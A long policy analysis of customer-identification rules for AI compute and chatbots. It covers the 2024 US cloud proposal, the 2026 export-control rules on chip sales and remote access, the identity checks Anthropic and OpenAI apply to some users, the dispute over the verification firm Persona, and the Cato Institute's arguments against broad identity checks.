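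Many of the rule's intended subjects would have a weak constitutional claim. In *United States v. Verdugo-Urquidez* (1990), the Supreme Court held that the Fourth Amendment did not protect the property in Mexico of a Mexican citizen with no substantial voluntary ties to the United States. Foreign customers depend more on the Stored Communications Act, which Congress can change. That act is part of the Electronic Communications Privacy Act, and a pending Senate bill would extend parts of the wider statute to more service providers, according to Wiley Connect's *Congress Again Approaches Deadline for Extending FISA 702 Authorities*.

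### The records side by side

The table compares the fields in the 2024 proposal with what providers usually hold and what American authorities can demand. Where the Stored Communications Act does not name a field, the entry is an interpretation of its general terms. The CLOUD Act adds no fields but extends the powers in the fourth column to data stored abroad.

| Information | Under the 2024 proposal | Does the provider already have it? | Criminal investigation | National security investigation |
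|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name and street address | Required, and verified for foreign customers | Often, as the customer typed them | Subpoena | National security letter |
| Email address and telephone number | Required | Email normally, telephone sometimes | Subpoena | Letter, but scope disputed |
| Means and source of payment | Required, including card number or cryptocurrency wallet | Normally | Subpoena | Not by letter |
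| IP addresses and times of access | Required for foreign accounts | Usually | Subpoena | Letter, but scope disputed |
| Beneficial owners | Required, and verified if foreign | Sometimes, for large contracts | Probably a court order | Not by letter |
| Proof of identity | Copy or description kept | Some providers | Probably a court order | Not by letter |
| Size and dates of a training run | Reported to the Commerce Department | Can estimate from the bill | Probably a court order | Not by letter |
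| Customer's security practices and past incidents | Reported to the Commerce Department | Normally not | Little for the provider to hand over | Little for the provider to hand over |
| Files and messages | Not collected | Stores them but normally does not read them | Warrant | Section 702, for communications of foreign targets abroad |

The upper rows support the view that customers would lose little privacy. Providers need their customers' billing and contact details, and police can get those with a subpoena. The lower rows fit that view less well, since many providers have no business reason to ask who owns a quarter of a customer's company or whether anyone has stolen the company's models.

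Even the upper rows of the table make current records look more consistent than they are. Companies told the Commerce Department in 2021 that providers collect "no uniform set of data" before opening an account, and that they usually require an email address and a payment method. The Bureau of Industry and Security nevertheless wrote in its proposal that it believed many providers already collected the information it wanted. Both statements can be true if large companies ask for much more than small ones. In that case, the rule would add the most to records on people who rent from small companies.

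### From a typed name to a checked identity

At present, a customer can often give any name that the payment system will accept. If the name is invented, a subpoena for the account produces that name and a card number, and the investigator then has to ask the card company who owns the card. If the card was stolen or bought with cash, the investigator may still be unable to identify the customer.

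Under the rule, the provider would first check a foreign customer's identity. It would keep a copy or description of any document it relied on and a note of how it resolved any discrepancy. It would also have to recheck the information periodically, and customers would have to report new beneficial owners. The bureau estimated that identification, verification and record-keeping would take an employee an average of twenty minutes per customer, which is enough time to look at a passport but probably not to catch a skilled forger.

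Under the rule, the same subpoena would produce a verified name. The legal power would not change, but it would be more useful, and people tend to use a power more when it works better. Verification would also make mistakes more serious. If a hacker opened an account with a stolen identity, the investigator would have an innocent person's verified name and address. The bureau foresaw this and would require procedures to help people whose information a fraudster had used.

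Uniform records would make it easier to look for one person across several companies. An investigator who wants to find every account controlled by a particular engineer currently has to deal with different forms, some of which don't record who controls the account. If every provider recorded owners in the same way, the investigator could send each provider the same question. The rule would remove one practical obstacle to building a central database of ordinary customers, although it would not create one itself.

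### Records a company could not choose to delete

No general American law requires cloud companies to keep customer records. Under the Stored Communications Act, an investigator can ask a company to preserve existing records for 90 days and renew the request for another 90. But the investigator has to know which account to ask about before the company deletes its records.

The proposed rule's two-year minimum would also cover the IP address and time of each login used to confirm who controls the account. Read literally, the text would require a company to keep all ten years of login records on a ten-year customer for at least two more years. An IP address often reveals only a city or an office, but a long series of them could show roughly where someone who works alone and travels has been, and when. The Google location history in *Chatrie* drew partly on IP addresses, so a court might eventually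 find login records somewhat similar.

Google's experience with location data shows how quickly police can take up a new technique once they know the records exist. Google had collected the data to improve its apps and to help users remember where they had been. It received its first geofence warrant, the kind used in *Chatrie*, in 2016. It received 982 in 2018 and more than 11,000 in 2020, according to figures from Google that the Supreme Court cited. These warrants were for phone data, so their numbers can't be used to predict how many requests a register of cloud customers would attract.

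Cloud companies also publish general counts of government requests in their transparency reports. These are less informative about national security, because companies may disclose the number of national security letters only in wide bands, such as 0 to 499. The totals also do not show how often a request failed because the customer had given a false name, which would be the best indication of how much difference verification might make.

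In July 2025 Google moved location histories from its own servers to users' devices, and it told the Supreme Court that it could no longer answer geofence warrants for them. NC Criminal Law's *Supreme Court Rules that a Geofence Warrant Is a Search* (2026) reports that Justice Alito thought this was a good reason not to hear the case. A cloud company subject to the proposed rule could not do the same with its customers' identities, because the rule would require the company to keep them.

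Other companies might also see the records. The rule's limits on sharing need not apply to "threat information" passed to other providers or industry groups, and the proposed text does not define that term. The exception for lawful access could also permit sharing with other companies, because the Stored Communications Act limits what a provider may voluntarily give the government but does not stop it from giving account records to another private business.

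American agencies can legally buy personal information from data brokers without a warrant, as Mother Jones' *Privacy advocates push Dems to do something about warrantless surveillance* (2026) explains. A provider could arguably sell its customer records to a broker, which could then sell them to an agency. The proposed rule does not clearly prohibit such sales, though cloud companies have strong commercial reasons not to sell their customer lists, and European privacy law would often forbid it.

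### A startup renting eight chips

Suppose three founders in Nairobi each own a third of an AI startup. They rent eight chips for ninety days from a reseller in Dubai, which buys its capacity from an American cloud company. If each chip performs 10^15 operations per second, they could perform at most about 6.2 × 10^22 operations in that time. Biden's AI order set an interim reporting threshold of 10^26 operations, about 1,600 times as many, so that threshold would not require a report on their training run.

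At present the reseller might know only an email address and a card number, and the American company might know only the reseller. If the FBI suspected that someone had launched an attack from those servers, a subpoena to the American company might identify only the reseller in Dubai. The FBI would then have to persuade the reseller to help or ask the local authorities, and might still get only an email address.

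Under the rule, the reseller would have to verify the company and all three founders before opening the account, since each founder owns more than a quarter of the company. The reseller would record their addresses, payment details and logins. This would create a file on founders who had been nearly anonymous and whom nobody suspected of anything.

The file would still be in Dubai. The American company would have to give the Commerce Department the reseller's written identification program on request, but not the reseller's customer files. To get those, investigators would still need the reseller's cooperation or foreign legal help, unless a court decided that the American company controlled them. But the reseller could lose its supply of American chips if it did not keep proper records, and might not want to seem unhelpful. For customers like these, the rule would mainly guarantee that the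 information exists, which is a large change even if the government never asks for it.

### A laboratory renting forty thousand

A large French laboratory signs a contract directly with the American company for forty thousand chips over ninety days. At the same speed as before, the chips could perform at most about 3.1 × 10^26 operations. Even at 40 percent of that, the total would be above 10^26.

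The provider already knows the laboratory well. The provider's lawyers have negotiated the contract, its finance department has probably checked whether the laboratory can pay, and its engineers have planned the installation. The identity check might add details about a few executives and major shareholders, so the claim that little privacy is lost is mostly correct for the laboratory's identity.

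The AI training report would change much more. An official who wants the laboratory's records from the provider now needs an investigation and a legal demand naming the account. A subpoena is easy to justify, but someone still has to decide that this laboratory is worth investigating, and more detailed usage records require a judge's approval. Under the proposal, the provider would have to send the report simply because the training run was large. It would also include information that a subpoena to the provider could not produce today, such as the laboratory's history of security incidents.

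Automatic reports would also remove a cloud company's chance to object. In the *Chatrie* investigation, police first wanted further data on all 19 phones found near the bank, and settled for nine only because Google insisted on a narrower request. A cloud company that received an excessive demand for the laboratory's records could likewise push back or go to court. Under a standing duty to report, the company would have no individual demand to contest, and it would risk a penalty if it sent too little.

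Supporters of the report can reasonably answer that it is meant to find dangerous projects before anyone has grounds for suspicion. A government that had to wait for evidence of a crime might learn about a dangerous model only after someone had used it. This is a good argument for early warning, but supporters who make it concede that the report would give the government a new power.

Trump has revoked Biden's AI order. If the Commerce Department now finished the rule without this report, the laboratory might notice little more than extra paperwork, but the three founders in Nairobi could still have to prove their identities to rent eight chips.

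## Customer identification as leverage in trade policy

The Commerce Department has not finished the cloud rule it proposed in 2024, but in 2026 it began to demand much of the same information from other companies through two rules under export control law. Foreign companies that want advanced American chips, or want to keep renting them out, now often have to show that they know who their customers are.

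Tying an identity check to a sale gives the government leverage, because it can offer to relax the check or threaten to tighten it. Egan and Heim saw this leverage as a way to promote American AI standards, but it would work just as well in a tariff dispute.

### A customer list in exchange for chips

Until January 2026, a company that applied to sell advanced AI chips to China could expect a refusal. On January 15, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) introduced case-by-case review for chips no more powerful than Nvidia's H200 or AMD's MI325X. The seller has to show that the sale will not delay chips for American customers, and that China will receive no more than half as much computing power in that type of chip as American customers do.

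The conditions also require the Chinese buyer to describe its "know your customer" procedures to the seller, which passes the description to the bureau. If the buyer plans to rent out the chips, the seller must also submit a list of intended remote users that are located in China, Macau, Russia, Belarus, Iran, North Korea, Cuba or Venezuela, or whose headquarters or ultimate parent is there. The buyer may not give remote access to military users, weapons programs or companies on the Entity List, the Commerce Department's blacklist. A buyer that rents out computing power also needs the bureau's agreement to pass a model trained on the chips to anyone the application did not disclose.

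Most customers of a cloud company in Shanghai are presumably in China, so the list would include nearly all the customers it expects for those chips. The rule has no minimum size, so a startup that wants one chip must be listed, as must a large technology company. Under the 2024 proposal, providers would have kept most customers' names, but under this rule the names go to the American government before any chips leave the United States. Other agencies that review the application can also see them.

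A list of customer names helps officials keep prohibited users away from the chips, which is the stated reason for collecting it, but the rule does not restrict the list to that use. The bureau expected only about 100 more license applications a year, so few sellers would have to submit lists, though a single list could name hundreds of customers.

The government also earns money from these sales. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips Destined for China* (2026) notes that the new policy came with higher US tariffs on chips in the same performance range. Loveless (2026), in *BIS Opens Door for Nvidia H200 & AMD MI325X Exports to China*, describes a 25 percent cut for the United States. An independent laboratory has to test samples from every shipment in the United States, so chips made abroad must enter the country first, and customs officers can then collect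 a tariff. Because a tariff does not make a chip less useful to an army, it is easier to understand as the price of a license.

### The limit of 760 chips

Chinese companies that could not buy the best chips could still rent them abroad. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) reports that Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand rose into the top ten importers of AI chips in the early 2020s, as data centers there began to sell computing power to China. The second rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors*, is a response to this trade. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) confirms that it appeared in the Federal Register and took effect on November 19, 2026.

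According to a passage quoted in Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), the rule is meant to stop foreign actors from using American computing power to "threaten U.S. national security and foreign policy interests". "Foreign policy interests" is a much broader category than "national security". The Bureau of Industry and Security's press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), gives the narrower purpose of preventing companies from getting around existing restrictions by using data centers in third countries.

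A supplier now needs a license if it knows that its chips are going to a data center, anywhere in the world, that will provide more than 12 million units of "total processing performance" to certain companies. These are companies with their headquarters, or their ultimate parent's headquarters, in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. To find a chip's total processing performance, the bureau multiplies its speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia's H100 performs about 990 trillion 16-bit operations per second:

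990 × 16 ≈ 15,800 units per chip

12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 chips

TechCrunch arrived at a similar figure of about 750, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

Running at full speed for ninety days, 760 of these chips could perform about 5.9 × 10^24 operations, a seventeenth of the 10^26 at which Biden's AI order would have required a report. The new limit measures how much computing power a customer can use at once, so a company that rents 1,000 chips for a short project could exceed it without training anything large. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) calls the limit "notably low" and notes that an earlier Biden rule let companies export more than twice as much without a license.

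### The customer's customer

Suppose a data center in Malaysia rents 1,000 H100s to an AI company in Singapore that has no Chinese owners. The Singaporean company uses the chips to train a model for a retailer in Shenzhen. The limit applies even though the data center has never dealt with the retailer, because it is providing computing power for a Chinese company's benefit. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) explains that the rule also covers a customer that merely supplies models to a Chinese company. The data center therefore needs to know what its customer sells and to whom.

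Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) advises data centers to check who owns each customer and ask how the customer will use the chips, including whether it will train models. It also recommends contracts that let the data center audit customers and cut off their access. A data center that follows this advice will know much more about its customers than their names and card numbers.

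The chip supplier must then find out how the data center checks its customers and whether any of them have owners in a restricted country. If the data center will not or cannot provide enough information, the supplier must resolve the problem before going ahead. Otherwise the law presumes that the supplier knows about a prohibited use. The same presumption would therefore apply whether a German data center withheld information for privacy reasons or to hide a Chinese customer.

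These checks continue after the sale. If a data center's Chinese customers grow past the limit, the bureau treats the change as a new transfer of the chips, even though nobody has moved them. Data centers that already exceeded the limit when the rule appeared have until February 17, 2027, to obtain a license.

The rule also requires a license to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whoever will use them. Companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States are exempt, but their supplier must report the shipments to the government every month. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), each report identifies the parties and their ultimate parents, the destination, any additional end users, the product, its computing power, the quantity and the date. Data centers that provide computing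 power only for recommending products or content, as online shops and social networks do, are also exempt if the supplier tells the bureau who the customer is, how much computing power it gets and what checks the supplier has made.

### Nvidia has to ask the questions

Both rules leave most of the questioning to chip sellers. To sell H200s to a Chinese cloud company, Nvidia or one of its distributors has to obtain the company's customer-checking procedures and its list of remote users. To supply a data center elsewhere, the seller has to ask about the data center's customers and record the answers. Nvidia therefore has a legal reason to demand customer data from its partners.

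The partners may find these demands hard to resist. A data center can argue with a government or take it to court, but if it refuses to answer Nvidia, it may not get its chips. Nvidia has also invested in cloud companies such as CoreWeave, and it has to question their competitors. A list of a competitor's largest customers would be commercially valuable. The January rule does not prohibit the seller from using the list for its own business, though contracts and competition law might.

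This makes a private company a new recipient of customer data. It may help keep the data out of government files, because Nvidia can turn down a suspicious buyer without telling officials about all the others. But it also creates a second collection of data that customers never agreed to. A startup that rents chips from a data center in Jakarta probably doesn't expect the chip manufacturer to know who the startup's owners are.

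### A power that Congress had not granted

The Bureau of Industry and Security used to tell companies that renting out computing power fell outside export controls, because the customer receives no chip, software or technology. It then supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would let it restrict foreign adversaries' access to chips through cloud services. By November 18, 2026, the bill had some bipartisan support but had not become law, according to WilmerHale. The bureau introduced the restriction anyway, under existing law. WilmerHale questions whether that law authorizes every part of the rule.

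The bureau also claims that some of these rentals were already illegal. A 2023 rule required a license for chips sent to third countries "for an entity" headquartered in China. The bureau now says the rule covered data centers where a Chinese company used more than half of the computing power, and it encourages companies that broke the rule to report themselves. National Law Review mocks the idea that the ban existed all along. Morrison Foerster calls the bureau's statements about past rentals contestable.

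According to TechCrunch, the rule describes the control as "a logical extension of existing controls". This resembles what Koops warned about, a transformation that looks like one more small step. The public also could not object beforehand, because export control law lets the bureau skip the usual consultation. The bureau is accepting comments until January 19, 2027, but companies have to comply in the meantime. Still, the change was hardly imperceptible, since law firms around the world were explaining it to their clients within days. It looks more like an openly announced expansion with a doubtful legal basis.

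### An ownership rule suspended for a trade deal

The Affiliates Rule, which concerns company ownership, is the best evidence that identity rules can become bargaining chips. On September 30, 2025, the Bureau of Industry and Security used it to extend the Entity List's restrictions to any company at least half owned, directly or indirectly, by listed firms. The bureau adds listed firms' shares together, so a startup faces the same restrictions if three of them each own 20 percent of it. Before the rule, a listed firm could set up a subsidiary under a new name and keep buying American technology until officials noticed.

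Six weeks later, the bureau suspended the rule for a year. In its Federal Register notice, it did not mention China or trade, and promised only to keep evaluating American security and foreign policy interests during the suspension. But on November 1, two days after Trump met China's president, Xi Jinping, in South Korea, the White House had listed the suspension among the American commitments in a trade deal. In return, China agreed to suspend new export controls on rare earths, metals that manufacturers need for products such as magnets and weapons.

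The subsidiaries had not become less dangerous in those six weeks. A defender of the deal could say that access to rare earths is itself a matter of national security. Even then, the government still traded one security benefit for another, though the trade may have been a good one.

The suspension also affected who could rent chips. The January rule forbids Chinese cloud companies from giving remote access to companies under Entity List restrictions. While the Affiliates Rule was suspended, a company half owned by listed firms was not automatically under those restrictions. The trade deal therefore allowed a cloud company in Shanghai to accept such a customer if no other restriction applied, even though the questions in the identity check stayed the same.

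The suspension was due to end on November 9, 2026. The same notice contained instructions for restoring the rule the next day unless the bureau extended the suspension. It is unconfirmed whether the rule returned. If it returned on schedule, that would reveal little about officials' motives, because they had set the date a year earlier. If the bureau extended the suspension as part of another trade agreement, that would be a second concession of the same kind. The remote access rule took effect ten days after the expiry date, but the timing alone does not show that the two are connected.

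Diplomacy also affects which countries the November rule restricts, because its list consists mainly of countries under an American arms embargo. The White House announced the end of the embargo on Cambodia in October 2025, and the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) removed the country from the list the following February. A company with headquarters in Phnom Penh could then fall outside the restriction, even though nothing about the company had changed. Katten's summary of the November rule still lists Cambodia, so a data center that relied on the summary might check the wrong customers.

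### Five countries that need a license

Officials chose Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil because they saw "an unacceptable risk of diversion" there, according to Jones Day. WorldECR (2025) reported that Singapore had warned companies in April 2025 not to use its territory to evade other countries' export controls, after suspicions that Nvidia chips had gone on from there to Malaysia. Singapore also charged three men with fraud after it came up in an American investigation into whether the Chinese AI company DeepSeek had evaded the restrictions on Nvidia's chips.

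When officials decide on a license for one of the five countries, they consider how well its export controls work, how much it cooperates with the bureau on enforcement, and American security and foreign policy. The first two criteria are closely related to smuggling, so a government could improve its companies' chances by inspecting shipments and prosecuting smugglers. The foreign policy criterion is vague enough to cover almost any disagreement with Washington.

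The Commerce Department says it may respond to countries that tolerate evasion with measures including import restrictions, The Vanguard USA reports. A Thai furniture maker could lose American customers because a data center in Bangkok failed to identify a Chinese client. A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) notes that the commerce secretary can add countries to the group after consulting the secretary of state or the national security adviser. Governments outside the group therefore also have a reason to cooperate.

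The exemption for American companies also favors them commercially in markets where the US government wants them to grow. An American cloud provider can build a data center in Malaysia without a license if it files monthly reports, while a Malaysian competitor has to apply for a license and wait. There is a security argument for this difference, since American officials can more easily inspect and punish a company based in the United States.

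It is still unclear how the five governments will respond. About a week before the rule appeared, Malaysia's trade minister said that data centers there would have to disclose their AI chip imports and power use. By then, the United States had been complaining about smuggling through Southeast Asia for more than a year. If Malaysia goes ahead, a second government will hold records on the same data centers.

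### National security or bargaining

Several features of the November rule fit a security purpose. It covers the route that Chinese companies were using, and it is consistent with earlier policy. Wise (2026), in *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities*, reports that officials had confirmed in May that a 2023 license requirement applies to companies based on where they are headquartered, wherever they operate. The exemption for recommendation systems also suggests a security purpose. Online shops and social networks are among China's largest businesses, so officials who wanted to cause as much economic harm as possible would hardly have exempted them.

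On the other side, Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year Review and 2026 Mid Year Update* (2026) observes that the government increasingly used export controls as a foreign policy tool, and less as a response to security concerns. The order of the two rules also fits this view. In January the government opened a way for Chinese companies to buy H200s, and in November it began to require a license when they rent more than about 760 of them abroad. Yet rentals are safer than sales, as Egan and Heim argued, because a provider can cut them off. A government that cared only about security would probably have restricted rentals before it allowed sales. The US government's best answer is that sales under the January rule also require a license and a list of users, but checking that list becomes much harder once the chips are in China.

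The rule's authorship does not settle the question either. In an unusual step, the bureau announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule and directed its release. WilmerHale takes the announcement as a sign that agencies disagreed about issuing the rule. The council handles security and the Treasury enforces financial sanctions, but the treasury secretary has also led trade talks with China.

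A better test is what persuades officials to relax a restriction. The rules are working as security measures if data centers get licenses by identifying their customers and countries earn better treatment by catching smugglers, and as leverage if relief comes after a government lowers its tariffs or buys American aircraft. By this test, the suspension of the Affiliates Rule was bargaining. The January rule does both, because the seller must meet security conditions and the government takes a share of the money. It is too early to judge the November rule, since companies are still applying for their first licenses. Outsiders may struggle to judge it later too, because the government normally keeps license applications confidential.

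In the deal over the Affiliates Rule, negotiators traded the restriction itself and did not need customer records. But such records could help in future talks. The lists that sellers submit under the January rule show which Chinese companies plan to rely on American chips, and a negotiator who had seen them could better judge how much a threat to stop sales would hurt.

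## Identity checks on ordinary users of AI models

The cloud rule and the export rules apply to people and companies that rent chips, so they don't require ordinary chatbot users to prove who they are. But by 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI were asking some users of their chatbots, Claude and ChatGPT, for passports.

### Passports and selfies at Anthropic

Around mid-April 2026, Anthropic announced on its help pages that some Claude users would have to show a government identity document and take a live selfie. The Free Press Journal called this a first for a major consumer chatbot and reported a backlash, with some users saying they would cancel their subscriptions.

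According to *Identity verification on Claude*, Anthropic may ask users to verify their identity when they try to use "certain capabilities", during routine checks on accounts, or for other safety and compliance reasons. Anthropic does not specify the capabilities. Its stated aims are to prevent abuse, enforce its usage rules and meet its legal obligations.

Persona Identities, a San Francisco company that verifies identities for many businesses, collects and stores the images. Anthropic decides how Persona may use them and for how long, and its staff can view them through Persona's system, for example when a user appeals. Anthropic promises not to train its models on the data, and not to share it more widely unless the law requires it. Anthropic does not state on its help page how long Persona keeps the images.

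In June, Anthropic added the checks to its privacy policy for consumer accounts, effective July 8, PPC Land reports. The policy, quoted in Biometric Update's *Update on identity, age verification for Claude prompts user pushback*, lists the number and birth date on the document, a photo or video of the user, and "facial geometry templates", measurements a computer can use to compare faces. An Anthropic spokesperson said the checks applied only to a small subset of users whose accounts the company had flagged but not banned, and gave them a way to appeal, according to SC Media's *Anthropic updates privacy policy to require government ID for some users* (2026). The help page is broader, also mentioning routine checks and access to certain capabilities.

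Anthropic's help page exists in two versions. In what appears to be the later one, Anthropic also asks organizations to verify themselves with a legal name, address and registration number. It says that verification data stays between the user, Anthropic and its "fraud prevention partners", where the other version named only Persona, so the data may have new recipients. In both versions, Anthropic says it uses the data only to confirm who users are, but the apparently earlier one let Persona use it to improve its fraud prevention. Anthropic could make these changes by editing a web page, though there may be good reasons for each of them.

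### OpenAI's layers of checks

OpenAI started by checking new sign-ups against sanctions lists, which name people and companies that governments have barred from doing business. Most users would never notice the check. Persona, which runs it, says in a customer case study that it screens millions of people a month in 225 countries and territories, more than 99 percent of them automatically. Jake Brill, a product lead at OpenAI, said the company wanted to keep "bad people" out without making it hard to sign up. Asking everyone for a government ID had seemed excessive, but he was already interested in verifying developers and businesses later.

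OpenAI introduced identity checks in 2025. Singh reported in the Indian newspaper Business Standard that organizations would need someone's government ID to unlock certain advanced models. According to OpenAI's *API Organization Verification*, the check now also covers some products, features and programs. A business may have to supply its registered name, address, tax number and intended use of the models, which OpenAI may check against official records. An individual supplies a government ID and sometimes a selfie. Advertisers also have to verify their businesses, which has little to do with dangerous AI. People who fail the check keep the access they already had. OpenAI also occasionally asks ordinary users for identification, and *Why am I being asked to verify my identity?* cites "compliance and security measures" as the reason.

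The strictest checks are for Daybreak, OpenAI's program for cybersecurity specialists. According to OpenAI, an individual needs a paid plan, a verified identity and a physical security key, a small device that proves the right person is logging in. In return, some models refuse fewer requests about hacking. Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* reports that Persona runs the identity check and that OpenAI also considers signals such as the condition of the applicant's device. Persona's chief executive, Rick Song, says OpenAI's policy is to keep verification data for one year.

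### What the law requires

Both companies cite compliance as a reason for their checks, but neither names a law that requires it to collect passports from chatbot users. American sanctions law bars companies from dealing with people on sanctions lists, which gives OpenAI a reason to screen names, but it does not require them to check everyone who signs up. Some countries require age checks for some online content, but a company can often confirm that someone is an adult without learning their name.

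The law regulates how companies handle the data more closely. Illinois requires companies to get consent before collecting facial geometry and sets penalties of $1,000 to $5,000 per violation, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic’s new privacy policy collects biometric data from flagged Claude users*. Anthropic has to answer valid legal demands, so the police could obtain a Claude user's passport photo even though no legislator decided that Anthropic should collect it.

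### The dispute over Persona

On February 16, 2026, three security researchers published an analysis of 2,456 files of Persona's code. They had found the files openly accessible at a web address that Persona had set up for government work. Gioino (2026) reports in *Discord distances itself from Peter Thiel–backed verification software* that the code listed 269 possible checks, including comparing faces with those of politicians and searching for news that linked people to terrorism or espionage. Discord, a chat platform, had recently tested Persona for age checks and confirmed that it had stopped.

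The most alarming allegation was that Persona sent OpenAI users' data to the government. The code contained a feature for filing suspicious activity reports with FinCEN, the US Treasury's financial crime bureau. DL News quoted the researchers as saying that the company taking ChatGPT users' passport photos also ran a government platform that filed such reports. Many readers concluded that their selfies were going to the Treasury.

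Song denied this in emails that one of the researchers published in full (vmfunc, 2026, *the watchers, pt. 2*). He wrote that financial institutions use the feature with their own filing credentials, and that Persona does not send FinCEN any data it processes for OpenAI. He said the code includes every feature Persona offers, regardless of which ones a customer uses. This is plausible, since a bank and a chat platform need different checks. The files were evidence of what Persona's software was able to do, not of what it did for OpenAI.

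The researchers also found that Persona had run a server called "openai-watchlistdb" since November 2023, about 18 months before OpenAI publicly disclosed any identity requirements. Public records of security certificates confirm that the server existed. Song replied that the server compares names, birth dates and countries with public sanctions lists, uses no face recognition and stores nothing. Both sides agreed that this screening takes place but disagreed about whether it went further, which vmfunc could not check from outside.

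A third suspicion came from the name of another server, "onyx", which is also the name of a surveillance tool used by US immigration authorities. Song said an engineer had named it after a Pokémon. The researchers had found no reference to immigration enforcement in the code, but some of Persona's junior employees received violent threats.

Harris (2026), Persona's director of security, wrote in the company's *Post-incident review* that the exposed files were a more readable version of code that every visitor's browser already downloads, and that they contained no customer data. He admitted that Persona's security policies had been unclear.

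Persona then hired the security firm Trail of Bits to examine its code for three weeks. *An independent code review of Persona's data practices* (Song, 2026) reports that the firm found no evidence of a backdoor for law enforcement or of face data going to police or financial databases, and confirmed that the software limits the storage of biometric data to three years. The reviewers saw no customer data, and Song concedes that a company determined to hide something could do so outside the code. The review makes the allegation about FinCEN less likely, and nobody has produced evidence that any OpenAI user's data went there.

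When vmfunc published the emails, Persona had fully answered six of the researchers' 18 questions. It had not explained whether the police can obtain data about people whom a customer screens and rejects, or what legal process the police would need.

### The case for checking users

OpenAI's argument for its cybersecurity program starts from the fact that attackers and defenders want the same help. A model that can find weaknesses in a hospital's network is useful to the hospital's security team and to a gang that wants to extort the hospital. A company that cannot tell the two apart has to help both or refuse both. In *Trusted Access for Cyber の申請*, a Japanese application form, OpenAI says that identity checks and details of the applicant's work reduce the risk enough for it to offer more powerful capabilities to more defenders. OpenAI does not expect these measures to stop all misuse.

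This is a good argument, because the identity check gives people access they would otherwise not have. Users who prefer anonymity can keep the standard model. The check also makes bans more effective. OpenAI lets each person verify only one account or organization, so a banned user who needs verified access cannot return just by creating a new email address. Someone who has shown a passport may also hesitate to attack a hospital. The company can get all these benefits without routinely reporting to the government.

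### The Cato Institute's eight premises

The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, thinks governments should be very reluctant to require identity checks on ordinary users of AI models. It divides the case for know-your-customer (KYC) checks into eight premises and argues that they do not hold for AI.

The first premise is that Americans are generally free to do business and to decide what records to keep. Cato does not dispute this, and supporters of identity checks can accept it too. Under this premise, Anthropic may ask customers for a passport, and customers may stop using its services if they don't want to provide one.

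KYC is based on the assumption that some kinds of transaction are especially risky. Cato imagines a law that makes AI companies monitor customers who do cybersecurity work. The law might cover routine security updates as well as attempts to break into a network, and companies afraid of penalties would flag every borderline case. Startups might then avoid cybersecurity altogether. A law could reduce this problem by following OpenAI's approach, in which anyone can ask about security but only people who want fewer refusals have to verify their identity.

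The third premise is that other measures are inadequate. Cato would first try higher penalties, better-funded enforcement and stronger cybersecurity practices. These would help whether or not a law required identity checks. But a higher penalty does little to deter someone investigators cannot identify, and waiting for the results of policy experiments is risky if models are improving quickly.

Fourth, supporters assume that knowing more about customers leads to better enforcement. Cato points to bank reporting, which produces millions of reports but, by Cato's count, few investigations. This is strong evidence against copying the banks' reporting system but weaker evidence against checking identities, because an AI company can refuse or ban a customer without an investigation.

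The fifth premise is that companies can recognize the risky transactions. Cato describes a security tester working for a rural hospital and a ransomware gang member who type the same request. The company can't tell them apart without knowing more about them, and the criminal will lie. Supporters of identity checks could use the same example, since identity is most useful when the requests themselves reveal nothing. Some criminals will use forged documents or switch to open-weight models, which they can download and run on their own computers. How much switching matters depends on how far those models lag behind the restricted ones.

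Cato's case is strongest against the sixth premise, that companies will not collect too much or misuse what they collect. Descriptions of customers' security work could reveal unfixed weaknesses, and a thief who stole thousands of these descriptions would have a list of targets. Researchers and journalists might stop asking legitimate questions if they thought the government could read them. Thieves also want identity documents. In 2025, hackers obtained the government IDs of more than 70,000 Discord users through an outside contractor, according to Gioino. A law could require companies to delete documents after checking them and forbid them to store descriptions of customers' work alongside customers' identities. This would limit the damage from a breach but leave less evidence for investigating an attack.

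The last two premises are that detection leads to enforcement and enforcement benefits the public. Cato expects agencies to struggle with criminals abroad and pursue American startups instead, which would help the largest AI companies. It also warns that the government could quietly turn AI companies into its agents, as the bank-reporting statute lets the Treasury do with financial institutions. Bans could make the checks useful even if prosecutions are rare, but they do not address the risk that the government will use AI companies as agents, which would be easier if the companies had already built the verification system.

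Cato considers KYC sensible in one situation, when an AI company gives a small group of partners early access to its most capable systems. This is close to Egan and Heim's original idea of checking only the few customers who could train a leading model.

### From 200 people to 100 million

The two sides disagree more about checks on everyone else, largely because many more people are involved. Suppose ten developers are training frontier models and each has to identify twenty owners, directors and key employees. Suppose also that a million people each have one cloud account. These round numbers are only for comparison. For chatbots, Persona's case study puts OpenAI's active users at 100 million when it was choosing a screening company, and ChatGPT has grown a great deal since then. The last column assumes that the check wrongly flags 1 percent of people.

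| What triggers the check | People who must identify themselves | People wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Training a frontier model | 200 | 2 |
| Opening any cloud account | 1,000,000 | 10,000 |
| Opening any chatbot account | 100,000,000 | 1,000,000 |

A developer's lawyer could sort out two mistakes in a morning. At twenty minutes each, the time the Commerce Department allowed for checking one cloud customer, one full-time employee would need about 167 years to sort out a million mistakes. A company that checks every chatbot user therefore has to let software make most of the decisions.

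Song told vmfunc that more than 99 percent of the matches Persona finds on lists of sanctioned people and politically exposed persons, such as senior officials, are false. Twenty entries on the lists cause over 40 percent of the false matches, so some people are probably falsely matched whenever they open an account.

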